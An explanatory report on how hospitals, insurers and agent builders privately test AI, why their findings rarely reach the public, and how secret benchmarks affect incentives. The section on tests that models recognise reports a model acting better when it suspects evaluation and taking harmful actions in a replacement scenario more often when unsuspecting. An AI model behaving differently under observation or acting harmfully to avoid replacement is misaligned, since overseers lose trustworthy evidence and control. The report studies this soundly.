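# Private testing of AI by the organisations that use it, and what the public learns about AI risk

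## Who tests AI systems and who sees the results

Private testing of AI means checking an AI system on an organisation's own tasks and data and keeping the results in house. Hospitals, banks, insurers and software firms do it because general tests of an AI model tell them little about how it will handle their patients, loan files or code. Many organisations now have AI systems to test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Some private tests reveal failures that could hurt people, and it is unclear how much regulators, researchers and the public lose by not hearing about them.

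### An insurer and its claims agent

A hypothetical home insurer buys a claims agent from a software vendor. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and works towards a goal in a series of steps. This one opens the claim file, looks up the policy and drafts a letter accepting or refusing the claim. A human adjuster reads the draft before sending it. The vendor rents the agent's language model from a large AI laboratory rather than training its own, and adds the instructions, the document search and the links to the insurer's records.

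A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system (the term in EU law is "provider"). In this example, the laboratory that built the model and the vendor that built the agent are both developers. The insurer is the deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its customers.

The example is a little ahead of common practice. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. According to the minutes in NAIC (2026), he said that agentic AI in insurance was still mostly in early pilots, and that AI usually helps with claims by writing a summary for the adjuster. He included an agent that routes and pays claims among the uses that need the tightest controls.

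Before the invented agent goes live, the insurer's team runs it on 400 closed claims whose right answers experienced adjusters have already agreed on. This is an evaluation, a planned test of an AI system against stated criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them. It reserves "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as a vendor's advertised error rate.

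A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. If the insurer kept its 400 claims fixed and ran three vendors' agents on them, it would have its own benchmark. The insurer's test is a private evaluation, which means its tasks, method and results stay inside the organisation that ran it or paid for it. Outsiders therefore cannot run it themselves and dispute the result, as they can with a public benchmark.

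Much testing is only partly public. In *IBIB* (2026), employees of Iterate.ai, which itself sells commercial AI systems, compare eleven such systems. They publish the scores by name but withhold the test questions and reference answers, and they acknowledge the drawback: "A private corpus is unfalsifiable by the reader."

Suppose the insurer's test turns up six drafts in which the agent wrongly refuses a water-damage claim, citing an exclusion that the customer had paid to remove. The removal is recorded in an endorsement, a separate page that amends the policy, and the agent seems to have ignored that page. This is a finding, meaning a failure or risk that an evaluation or monitoring has revealed, whether or not it harmed anyone. These drafts harmed nobody because the claims had closed long ago.

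The agent might go live with the fault. If a wrong refusal reaches a customer who then cannot pay for repairs, that is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. If the adjuster notices the error and throws away the letter, that is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

Usage is less settled than these definitions suggest. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes "near harm", while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts only events that led to harm. The adjuster's catch would therefore meet the database's definition but not the OECD's. Laws set their own thresholds, which tend to be even narrower.

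### Who hears about the six letters

The insurer's own testers know most about the failure itself. They have the claim files, the right answers and the agent's drafts, and perhaps nobody else has all three. Information about what AI tools do in real settings sits with the organisations that deploy and use them, and Kalkar and colleagues add that often nobody collects it. An insurer that trusted the vendor's brochure instead of testing would have no finding to keep secret. Even when an insurer has a finding, it may not reach many people inside the firm. Imsirovic told the regulators to look for cases where monitoring led somebody to adjust a threshold, limit the model's use or add human review, and said that a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence.

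If the insurer finds a fault, the vendor is the outsider most likely to hear about it, because the insurer wants it repaired. But the insurer needs the right to test the product, and Imsirovic warned that contract terms such as testing rights and notice of important updates can be hard to get. A deployer may also depend on its vendor for evidence about its own system. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its algorithmic system. When the state's Office of the Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide a credible, complete and timely answer, which weakened the audits.

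Whether the laboratory that built the model learns anything depends mostly on the vendor. If the agent sends its requests to the laboratory's servers, the laboratory could in principle inspect them, though a fluent refusal letter looks much the same whether or not the policy supports it. If the vendor instead runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the laboratory can't see the requests at all. For this reason, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that incident reporting should cover the whole chain of organisations involved in a deployment.

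Regulators, however, can demand answers. NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement* is a set of questionnaires for state examiners, which twelve states piloted in 2026. Under the September draft, insurers must report how many generative and agentic models they use in claims handling. They must also describe how they validate the systems they built or bought, including the frequency, scope and method of their tests, and how they find and resolve errors. The supplement gives examiners a common way to gather evidence and is not a certification, rating or new law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*.

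The examiners keep the answers confidential, under whatever authority their state gives them. A regulator can therefore know about the six letters while policyholders, rival insurers and academic researchers do not. The fact that a finding is unpublished does not show that the people with the power to act on it are unaware of it.

The examiner may also learn nothing. The questionnaires are optional for regulators, and the questions about testing are mostly about procedure, so an insurer could answer many of them without mentioning a particular failure. Another questionnaire collects details of high-risk models, but the insurer sets the criteria for high risk.

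California's insurance department is surveying insurers on how they use and govern AI and on the role of outside vendors, with replies due on 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Connecticut has gone further by proposing ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions, Rodriguez reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (2026). A duty to test would produce findings at firms that currently have none, which a survey cannot do because it only collects what insurers already know.

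*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews literature reporting that developers decide which outside researchers get access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing that access or facing legal threats. The insurer's agent is harder for outsiders to study than the underlying model because it runs inside the firm and works on customers' files. Published statements are a poor substitute for access. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the leading AI laboratories, observe that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. The same doubt would apply to an insurer's announcement that its agent had "performed well in testing".

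The public has the least information. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused may never learn that software drafted the refusal letter. Public incident databases rely largely on media reports and submissions, as Sidhu and colleagues describe, so they will probably miss an error that nobody recognised as an AI error.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a way to share different parts of a finding with most of these audiences. Their proposal covers evaluations by independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies for which California and Connecticut passed laws in 2026. The company under test and the body that supervises the evaluators would get the full report, as would a regulator or court if something needed correcting. The vendor and the insurer would each get the findings about their own system, without the other's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would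 get anonymous summaries of recurring failures, and the public would get a short statement of the evaluation's scope, result and limits. The proposal does not cover tests that an insurer runs in-house.

### That it fails, how often, and why

"Public knowledge of AI risk" can mean knowing that a failure exists, how often it occurs, or why it happens. A single disclosure may provide only one of these.

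The existence of a fault is the easiest thing to share. An insurer could report in one sentence that claims agents can overlook endorsements. Any other insurer could then check its own agent for the same fault without any of the first insurer's customer data.

How often the failure occurs is harder to establish, even for the insurer. Six bad drafts in 400 is 1.5%, but the agent can only make this mistake on a file that contains an endorsement of the relevant kind. If 30 of the 400 files did, the failure rate where failure was possible is 6 in 30, or 20%. Those 30 files are the exposure, meaning how often a system is used in a way that could cause a given harm, and exposure is the denominator of any failure rate. Because 30 is a small sample, a standard 95% confidence interval around that 20% runs from roughly 10% to 37%, so even the testers know the rate only loosely.

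An outsider who hears of six complaints about an AI system can't tell how often it fails without knowing how much it was used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for self-driving cars. US rules require manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. These reports are useful for noticing crashes, but they don't adjust for miles driven, so a company that drives more will tend to report more crashes whether or not its cars are worse. A study of Waymo's cars could calculate a crash rate because it had the mileage for 7.14 million miles of driverless operation, which came from the operator.

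Lin and colleagues point out that the operator usually has the best exposure data and knows most about the circumstances of each failure, but also has an interest in how the evaluation comes out. They do not think this makes operators' evaluations invalid, and they accept that a meaningful evaluation often needs the operator's access. They recommend openness about definitions, data access and assumptions, with independent replication where feasible. For an insurer, that would mean publishing at least the 30 along with the 6.

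The cause of the error is also hard to establish. The vendor's document search may have failed to open the endorsement. The model may have read it but failed to apply it because the file was long, or the vendor may have instructed the agent to rely on the main policy. An update could also have changed the agent's behaviour without any change by the insurer, a possibility that Imsirovic raised with the regulators. Identifying the cause requires access to the vendor's software and perhaps the model, and deployers rarely have the information they would need from developers. The vendor and the laboratory, meanwhile, lack the claim files. Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

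The kinds of knowledge also differ in how widely they apply. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the system version, setting and users that the evaluators examined. On that view, the 20% figure applies only to this insurer, this version of the agent and this mix of policies, and another insurer would be wrong to assume the same figure. It is still worth telling other insurers that such agents can miss endorsements, so that they can check their own. A cause may apply most widely, because if the fault lies in the model, every system built on that model may have it.

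### Lost knowledge or unshared knowledge

Whether private testing hides AI risk, as critics complain, depends on what would have happened without it. Private evaluations may take the place of public ones and so reduce what outsiders know, or they may produce knowledge that would otherwise not exist and that the owners don't share.

If private testing displaces public testing, outsiders should know less as private testing spreads. Firms that once published evaluations would stop, or experts and money would move from public benchmarks to in-house teams. If private testing adds to public testing, public testing should continue much as before, and the private findings should concern tasks and records that no public test could have covered. The answer may well differ by type of failure. No public benchmark could include this insurer's customer files, but a public test could use made-up policies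 to check whether a model loses track of an amendment in a long document. If the insurer's engineers would otherwise have helped to build that test, outsiders have lost a source of information.

If private testing is displacing open testing, that would be a reason to pull testing back into the open. If it is producing additional knowledge, the aim should be to get more of that knowledge shared without discouraging anyone from producing it. A duty to publish every failure could then do harm, because it would give firms a reason to look less hard. Matias and Zhang see a related problem in New York's 2026 law on the most advanced models, which they think gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting incidents. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

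## How deployers test AI on their own work

Private evaluations vary in care and cost, but most follow the same steps. Someone chooses test cases, writes down what a good answer looks like, scores the system's answers and decides whether the results are good enough for release. After release, the firm monitors how the system handles real work. Each step leaves a record, though some records would be much more useful to regulators or researchers than others.

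### From old files to a release decision

Firms usually draw their test cases from work they have already done. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with AI agents in use, including one whose agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment. Five of the teams had built a fixed test set, one from scratch with experts' answers and four from existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. Teams in quite different fields had settled on the same routine. They start with a small "golden" set of questions and agreed answers, collect real requests from users, and add these to the set as experts review them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that engineers also include unusual and deliberately hostile inputs.

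The faults a test can find depend on the cases chosen. The hypothetical insurer's 400 claims included 30 with a relevant endorsement, and its agent got six of those wrong. If the team had drawn its claims from a branch where few customers buy endorsements, it might have had only two such claims. At the same failure rate, the agent would have had a 64% chance of getting both right, in which case the testers would have missed the fault.

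This step leaves behind a test set. It is the record outsiders would most like to have, but also the hardest to share, because it is full of customers' files. Even if sharing were permitted, the five custom test sets that Pan and colleagues describe would be hard to reuse because their tasks were so specific to each business. One team that builds communication services had to adapt its agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so a standard test was not feasible.

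Staff experts then write the criteria. For a claims letter, they might require the right decision, a reference to the policy wording in force, and an explanation of how to appeal. The marking guide need not contain customer data, so outsiders could use it with few changes. Another insurer could adopt it, and a regulator could see whether the firm had ever looked for wrongful refusals.

Scoring is easiest when a fixed rule can settle the answer, as in software, where a program either passes its tests or doesn't. For most office work, a person has to read the output or a second language model has to grade it, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. All the interviewed teams that used a model as judge also kept people involved. The judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts checked the answers with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because a judge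 may miss the same errors as the model it is grading.

The scores alone are of little use to outsiders, who can't check them without the cases. A list of the answers where the experts overruled the judge would be more useful, because it would show other firms where automated grading goes wrong.

*Agent Testing & Evaluations*, a guide for practitioners, describes two ways to apply a release threshold. An engineer can attach a test report to the proposed change for a reviewer to read, or the software can block the release automatically when a metric falls below a set level.

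*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from companies' real tasks, includes a hiring task in which an agent reads 24 CVs and shortlists exactly six candidates. The agent passes if its F1 score is at least 0.6. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chosen candidates who are on the reference list of suitable candidates) and recall (the share of candidates on that list whom the agent chose). If the reference list also has six names, precision, recall and F1 all equal the number of correct choices divided by six, so the agent passes with four correct choices (0.67) but not with three (0.5). It can therefore turn away two suitable people and still pass, and its score would be the same if both belonged to a group that it regularly marks down.

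The insurer could make a similar mistake. Suppose it requires 95% accuracy and the six wrongful refusals are the agent's only errors. The agent scores 394 out of 400, or 98.5%, and goes live, even though it failed on a fifth of the files where this fault was possible. A separate threshold for claims with endorsements would have stopped the release, but somebody would have had to think of setting one.

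The release decision is probably the most useful record for a regulator, because it shows what the firm knew when it went ahead, but it may be hard to reconstruct. Infosys' *Enterprise AI evaluation architecture* describes an invented firm that keeps its test scores in a dashboard and its approval in meeting minutes, with no record connecting them. The firm's team had also pasted 12 of its test questions into the agent's instructions as worked examples, which inflated the score. Infosys notes that elements of the story appear in documented failures.

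### After release

Live monitoring produces far more data than any test. Commercial monitoring platforms record an agent's steps, running costs, response times, graded output quality and user feedback (Young, 2026, *Adoption Telemetry*). Firms also run A/B tests, where they send some cases to one version of a system and some to another, then compare the outcomes. Fifteen of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark set and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

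Live records also show how often people used the system and for what, which a test set does not. A firm could publish these counts without revealing any customer's file. The step-by-step logs are harder to publish safely, since 69% of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data.

From an A/B test, a firm learns which version did better, but both versions may be wrongly refusing the same claims. Feedback can also arrive late. The team handling medical insurance approvals learned about errors only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients. A careful firm adds each failure in live use to its test set, as the practitioners' guide recommends, so that the next version has to get that case right.

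Deployers have to keep testing because the underlying models keep changing. Pan and colleagues found that a team's instructions and tests become tied to one model's behaviour, and that a newer model can break a working agent. Some teams kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason.

### How many firms test, and how well

Besides the interviews, Pan and colleagues ran an online survey that received 306 valid responses from people who build agents. The main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot.

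The study's best-known figure is that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. It comes from a question that only 31 people answered, and they could tick several methods. About 23 ticked human review and about 16 a model as judge. The answers show that human review is common, but not that it is the main method in three-quarters of firms. Even if those 31 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 74% figure would run from about 57% to 86%.

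Pan and colleagues found their interviewees largely through professional networks and industry events, and only companies willing to talk took part, so the interviewees were not a random sample. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers distributed the survey through Berkeley events, an online course and social media. They recommend treating the results as qualitative evidence about how teams work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Data collection ended in November 2025, when teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which newer models have since overtaken.

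The study's sample is a further limit, and it matters more for the question of hidden knowledge. The study covers people who build agents, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams built them for outside business customers. A company that buys an agent and never tests it would be unlikely to appear, so the study probably overstates how much deployers in general test their AI.

Younger firms seem to test less thoroughly. Lu and colleagues invited 50 companies that sell AI products and belong to one startup accelerator to take a survey, and 27 replied. Seven of the 27 had no explicit evaluation criteria, and nine relied on inspecting a few golden samples by hand. Three had structured test sets with automated scoring, and six used A/B test results in development. In 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Seventeen reported low confidence that a new version was better than the last.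 The sample is so small that one company's answer changes a percentage by almost four points, and startups from one accelerator don't represent banks or hospitals.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* has a much larger sample, with 1,340 responses from late 2025. However, LangChain sells tools for monitoring and evaluating agents, the respondents were self-selected, and 63% worked in technology. In the survey, 52.4% reported offline tests, which run the system on a stored test set, and 37.3% reported online tests, which grade its live work. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some way of recording what their agents did, but 22.8% did no evaluation, so at least one in six kept records without evaluating the agent. If one of these agents is making a dangerous mistake, the records may contain evidence that nobody has checked.

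Passing an evaluation does not guarantee that an AI product will work for customers either. In VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of 157 enterprises had released an agent or AI feature within a year that passed their internal tests and then failed customers. A quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most commonly cited weakness was poor agreement between test results and real outcomes. This sample was also self-selected, from firms with at least 100 employees, and *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* advises treating the results as directional rather than precise.

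The monthly results support that advice. The share of respondents who let some changes go live on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, was 66% in the June survey. It was 75% in July and 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). Firms seldom reverse such plans in a month, so much of the swing may come from differences in who answered.

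The 50% figure also doesn't account for how many AI features each company released. A company that released 200 features and had one failure counts the same as a company whose only agent failed in its first week. A failure that reached customers could be anything from a garbled reply to a lost payment. Still, the survey is good evidence that there are many unpublished findings. Roughly 78 of these enterprises had seen a failure that their own tests missed, but other deployers can't learn what to look for from a percentage.

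### The hospital surveys

US hospitals provide better evidence, because the American Hospital Association surveys the whole sector every year and asks the deployers directly. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises research led by Paige Nong at the University of Minnesota on the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. Of those, 61% tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Healthcare Dive reports that these tests used the hospital's or health system's own data, so the figures are close to a direct measure of private evaluation.

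ONC, the US government's health IT office, reports higher figures from the same 2023 survey, with 80% of hospitals testing for accuracy and 73% for bias. Those figures include hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. The share that tested all or most of their models was 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, very close to Nong's results. By 2024, those shares had risen to 71% and 57%.

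Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 answers from a slightly wider group of hospitals to examine how the checks overlap. They found that 46.7% of hospitals tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch, while 32.6% did none of these three checks for most of their models.

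These surveys have limits. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for that. Hospitals reported on their own testing, and "evaluated for accuracy" could mean anything from an afternoon's work to a month's. In 2024, 15% of respondents could not say whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% could not say whether it had tested them for bias, although the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT.

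The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists several reasons Nong's team suggested for why hospitals skip testing. They include cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires testing, none of which involves secrecy.

Hospitals may test generative AI less than older predictive tools. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was drafting clinical notes from recordings of appointments. The study did not cover testing, but it found that 55% of hospitals using predictive AI had developed some of it themselves, compared with 29% of those using generative AI. Hospitals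 that build their own predictive models test more than those that buy them. If the same holds for generative AI, the move towards bought tools will leave a larger share of hospital AI without a local test.

### What the tests measure

Most deployers test whether the system does the job and what it costs. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 80% of those with deployed agents had built them to raise productivity and 12% to reduce risk. The interviewed teams most often measured the gain by the time a task took from start to finish. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with alternatives such as existing software or human staff. Without that comparison, an insurer, for example, can't tell whether its agent wrongly refuses more claims than its adjusters do.

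Deployers pay less attention to harm and bias than to performance. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% of respondents ranked technical performance as their top challenge, and 3% chose the category that covered bias, accountability and explaining decisions. Only 29 people answered, and a low rank doesn't mean they thought the subject unimportant. Four of the 27 companies in Lu and colleagues' survey named safety or compliance risks among their main technical challenges, while 16 named unstable output. Hospitals also test for bias less often than for accuracy. Larger firms worry more about security. In LangChain's survey, it was the second most common obstacle to putting agents into production among firms with over 2,000 employees.

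Many teams deal with unsafe actions by restricting the agent instead of testing it. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read records but not change them, and three ran theirs in a simulated or sealed-off environment. These restrictions may well protect customers better than more testing would. But nobody learns what the agent would do without them, which the firm will want to know if it decides to loosen them.

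Ordinary accuracy tests can reveal safety problems, because in insurance and medicine a wrong answer is often the harm itself. But a single accuracy score counts a wrongful refusal and an overpayment as equal errors. Sorting the insurer's errors by who would have borne the loss takes little extra work and makes the test informative about harm. Unsafe actions, such as changing a record without permission, are harder to catch because the final letter can look perfect. To find them, testers have to check the agent's intermediate steps, including which tools it used and whether it stayed within its permissions. The practitioners' guide recommends this, but the surveys give no figure for how many firms do it.

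### Has testing moved or grown?

There is little sign that private testing has replaced public testing. Researchers are still publishing many new benchmarks. Lu and colleagues compared theirs with more than 90 others, many from 2025 and 2026. They also cite an analysis of 43 benchmarks and 72,342 tasks, which found that agent development concentrates on programming and neglects the occupations where most human work takes place. Private tests of claims letters or hospital risk scores mostly cover tasks that public tests had not covered. Private testing grew between 2023 and 2024 at hospitals whose main alternative was to trust the vendor.

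So private testing seems mostly to add to public testing rather than replace it. It is unclear how much it adds, because the agent surveys are unrepresentative and the hospital surveys cover only one sector. None of the surveys asked whether a firm had stopped publishing its tests, or what its evaluation engineers would otherwise have worked on, so skilled people could be leaving public benchmark work without the surveys showing it.

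Only some deployers have the large store of undisclosed safety knowledge that critics describe. VentureBeat's respondents evidently had findings that outsiders would want. Other deployers often have nothing to disclose, because the hospital never ran the bias test or the firm never read its logs. Hospitals that skip testing are more often small, rural or independent. These hospitals tend to buy models designed around other hospitals' patients, so they most need a local test.

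## What private and public evaluations each reveal

A hospital or insurer that runs no tests of its own has to rely on published ones, whose scores are hard to trust. Language models are trained on text from much of the internet, including test questions and answers that people have posted there. When test questions appear in the training data, which is called contamination, a right answer may show only that the model has memorised the question.

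Truong, Wang and colleagues' *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* gives an early example of contamination from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Newer models are far more capable, but contamination persists. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, compares four models on MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning competitions. Meta's researchers read the transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes seemed to recall winning solutions. Those two models had the highest scores of the four, so a buyer who relied on the scores might have been paying partly for memorised solutions.

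The hypothetical insurer's 400 closed claims were never on the internet, but they won't necessarily stay secret. Truong and colleagues point out that anyone who tests a model on a developer's servers has to send it the questions, which the developer can log. The insurer would need a contract that forbids training on its inputs, or fresh claims for each round of testing.

### Hidden tests and the incentive to prepare for everything

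A published test can mislead even if none of its questions leak. A developer that knows which tasks a leaderboard scores has a reason to work on those and neglect the rest. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this as a game. An evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society announces how it will score models, and a developer then builds whichever model it expects to score best.

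An evaluator that publishes a fixed list omitting some tasks can't guarantee that the developer will build the model that is best for society. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a hidden list, the developer has to prepare for everything that might be on the list. The loss to society is then at most 4B × D. B is the largest gap between any two models on any task. D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the developer's guess about the list differs from the tasks' real importance, so a developer that guesses perfectly builds the model that is best for society.

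A score based on one task is very noisy, so the evaluator will want to draw several. Drawing *k* tasks cuts the score's variance to roughly 1/*k*, but it also shows the developer more of the list. Under the paper's assumptions, the loss after *t* rounds is at most 4B × *kt* / (*kt* + N), where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 1,000 tasks and 20 drawn each round, this limit is about 0.08B after the first round and passes B after the seventeenth. It is then no longer useful, because the loss can never exceed B. The paper's remedy is to keep adding new kinds of task, because drawing fresh questions from the same hidden mix only delays the problem.

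When the insurer sends failed drafts back to the vendor, the vendor can fix those particular cases, which will raise the next score whether or not the agent has improved in general. The insurer should therefore keep a set of test claims whose results the vendor never sees.

### Tests that models recognise

A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Meta used a second language model to read Muse Spark's written reasoning on nine tests of its behaviour and flag any sign that Muse Spark was treating the input as a possible test. According to the report's summary, it flagged 19.8% of cases on public benchmarks and 2.0% on internal ones. The detailed section gives 17.6% and 1.0%, which the results for the individual tests support.

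These figures give each test equal weight, however many answers it produced, which makes the gap look wider than it was for a typical answer. Two versions of one public test, DeceptionBench, had rates of about 36%, while the other four public tests ranged from 7% to 12%. Pooling all the answers gives about 10% for the public tests and 1% for the internal ones. The difference is still large, but secrecy may not be the cause. Meta suggests that the model's training data may have included material about the public tests, or that the internal scenarios may have looked more realistic. The tests also covered different subjects, since DeceptionBench is designed to get a model to lie, whereas the internal tests covered flattery and unclear requests.

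Other results in the same report suggest that the type of scenario matters at least as much as secrecy. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, ran its own internal alignment tests on Muse Spark and found the highest rate of test recognition it had seen in any model. But on public tests of chemical and biological knowledge, the model voiced suspicion at most 2.1% of the time. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, shows a similar spread. The updated model suspected a test in 0.8% of cases on the internal flattery test, but in 75% on Agentic Misalignment, a published test in which an email agent at an invented company faces being replaced.

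A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In April, Meta found a statistically significant difference on three tests, and the model did better on all three when it voiced suspicion. On AbstentionBench, which checks whether a model declines questions it can't answer, it was right 82% of the time when it voiced suspicion and 57% otherwise. Since it did so in only 8.5% of cases, this would raise the overall score by about two points. The possible distortion was larger in July, when the updated model took a harmful action in 0.3% of the Agentic Misalignment runs where it voiced suspicion and 4.1% of the others. Its rate of harmful actions in a real office could therefore be nearly four times its overall test rate of 1.1%.

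Meta cautions that something else, such as the wording of particular questions, could explain both the suspicion and the better behaviour. The classifier detects only suspicion that the model writes down, so the true rates of suspicion may be higher.

A deployer has an advantage over any benchmark maker because it can use real work as test cases. The insurer can test an agent on closed claims from its own system, which look like ordinary claims because they are real. The agent might still notice that every date is two years old, so the safest check is to watch it work on live files.

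Only the deployer's test covers the whole system. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent's risky behaviour comes from its planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the underlying model. It describes HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses assemble their own agents from templates. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. A public test of the model would not show the effects of an instruction that a customer's staff had added.

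### What outsiders lose

Private tests have serious weaknesses. Outsiders can't rerun them, look through the wrong answers for a pattern, or check that the questions measured what the firm says they did. They also can't compare results across firms. Suppose two insurers use the same claims agent, which fails on a fifth of files with a relevant endorsement and on no others. The agent scores 98.5% at the first insurer, where 7.5% of files have such an endorsement, as in the earlier example, and 92% at the second, where 40% do. Anyone who saw only the two scores would conclude that the second insurer had bought a worse product.

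A firm can also run many private tests and publish only the best result. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on anonymous answers, and published only the strongest.

The evaluator may have its own interest in the result. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2024) examines companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to AI developers and also rank those developers' models on secret tests. Such a company has an incentive to write questions that suit its clients. But Bansal and Maini argue that bias can arise even when everyone acts honestly, because the same experts may write the training answers and later judge the models trained on them.

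They simulated this with two language models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both judges then compared the two copies' answers to 805 new requests. Claude chose the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time. GPT-4o chose its own copy 51% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference on its own. But Claude chose the Claude-trained copy almost 12 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did, although both judged the same answers. The experiment used one pair of models and no human experts, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how large it is on real leaderboards.

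The team that tests an agent has often spent months getting it ready, so deployers have an ordinary conflict of interest even though most don't sell training data. The simulation applies more directly to firms that use a language model to grade their agent. If the grader and the agent come from the same developer, the grader may rate the agent's letters highly for reasons unrelated to whether the decision was right.

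### Secret questions, public design

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's content secret but publish its design, in order to keep the benefits of secrecy without losing public trust. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design is the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that the scores measure it.

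One model for private evaluations is the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly withholds the images it uses to test face recognition software but publishes its protocols and error rates. Stanford publishes nearly everything in its HELM benchmark, at the risk that models will be trained on the test items, though it withholds some items from the medical version to protect patients.

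The paper is inconsistent about whether scoring should be public. It defines the scoring rule as part of a test's content, which it says should stay secret, but it also argues that scoring criteria should be public. This matters a lot for a deployer's test, because the hiring agent described earlier could turn away two suitable candidates out of six and still pass, and nobody could tell without knowing the pass mark.

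None of the paper's five case studies covers a company testing AI on its own work, and such companies have a different reason for secrecy. The College Board hides questions so that nobody can prepare for them, and it can release them once it stops using them. The insurer hides claims because they contain customers' details, which will still be private in ten years. The test's content would therefore have to stay secret permanently, and outsiders would depend even more on its design.

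How much a firm gives away by publishing its test design depends on the business. A hospital testing a model that predicts sepsis gives away little, since the definition of sepsis is in the medical literature. The insurer would show rivals which claims it plans to automate, and show claimants' lawyers how it interprets its own exclusions. A bank would be worse off, because a proper description of its fraud detection test would have to list the signs of fraud it looks for, and fraudsters would read the list. A software firm testing an unreleased product might have to reveal the product.

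The proposal therefore suits hospitals well and banks' fraud teams badly. Insurers could use a weaker version, keeping the detailed marking guide private and publishing only the type of failure tested for, the number of relevant cases and the number of failures. This would reveal little about their business.

Publishing the design also doesn't show that the firm followed it. People trust NIST partly because it has no product to sell, and outside specialists review the SAT. An insurer has neither advantage, so someone independent, such as a state examiner, would have to look at the actual claims.

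### How thin the public record is

As long as deployers keep their results private, outsiders depend on what developers publish about their products. Staufer and colleagues recorded this information for AI agents available at the end of 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available, could do general-purpose work with little supervision, and either had many users or had a major company behind them. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public documents and correspondence with the developer, without doing any testing themselves.

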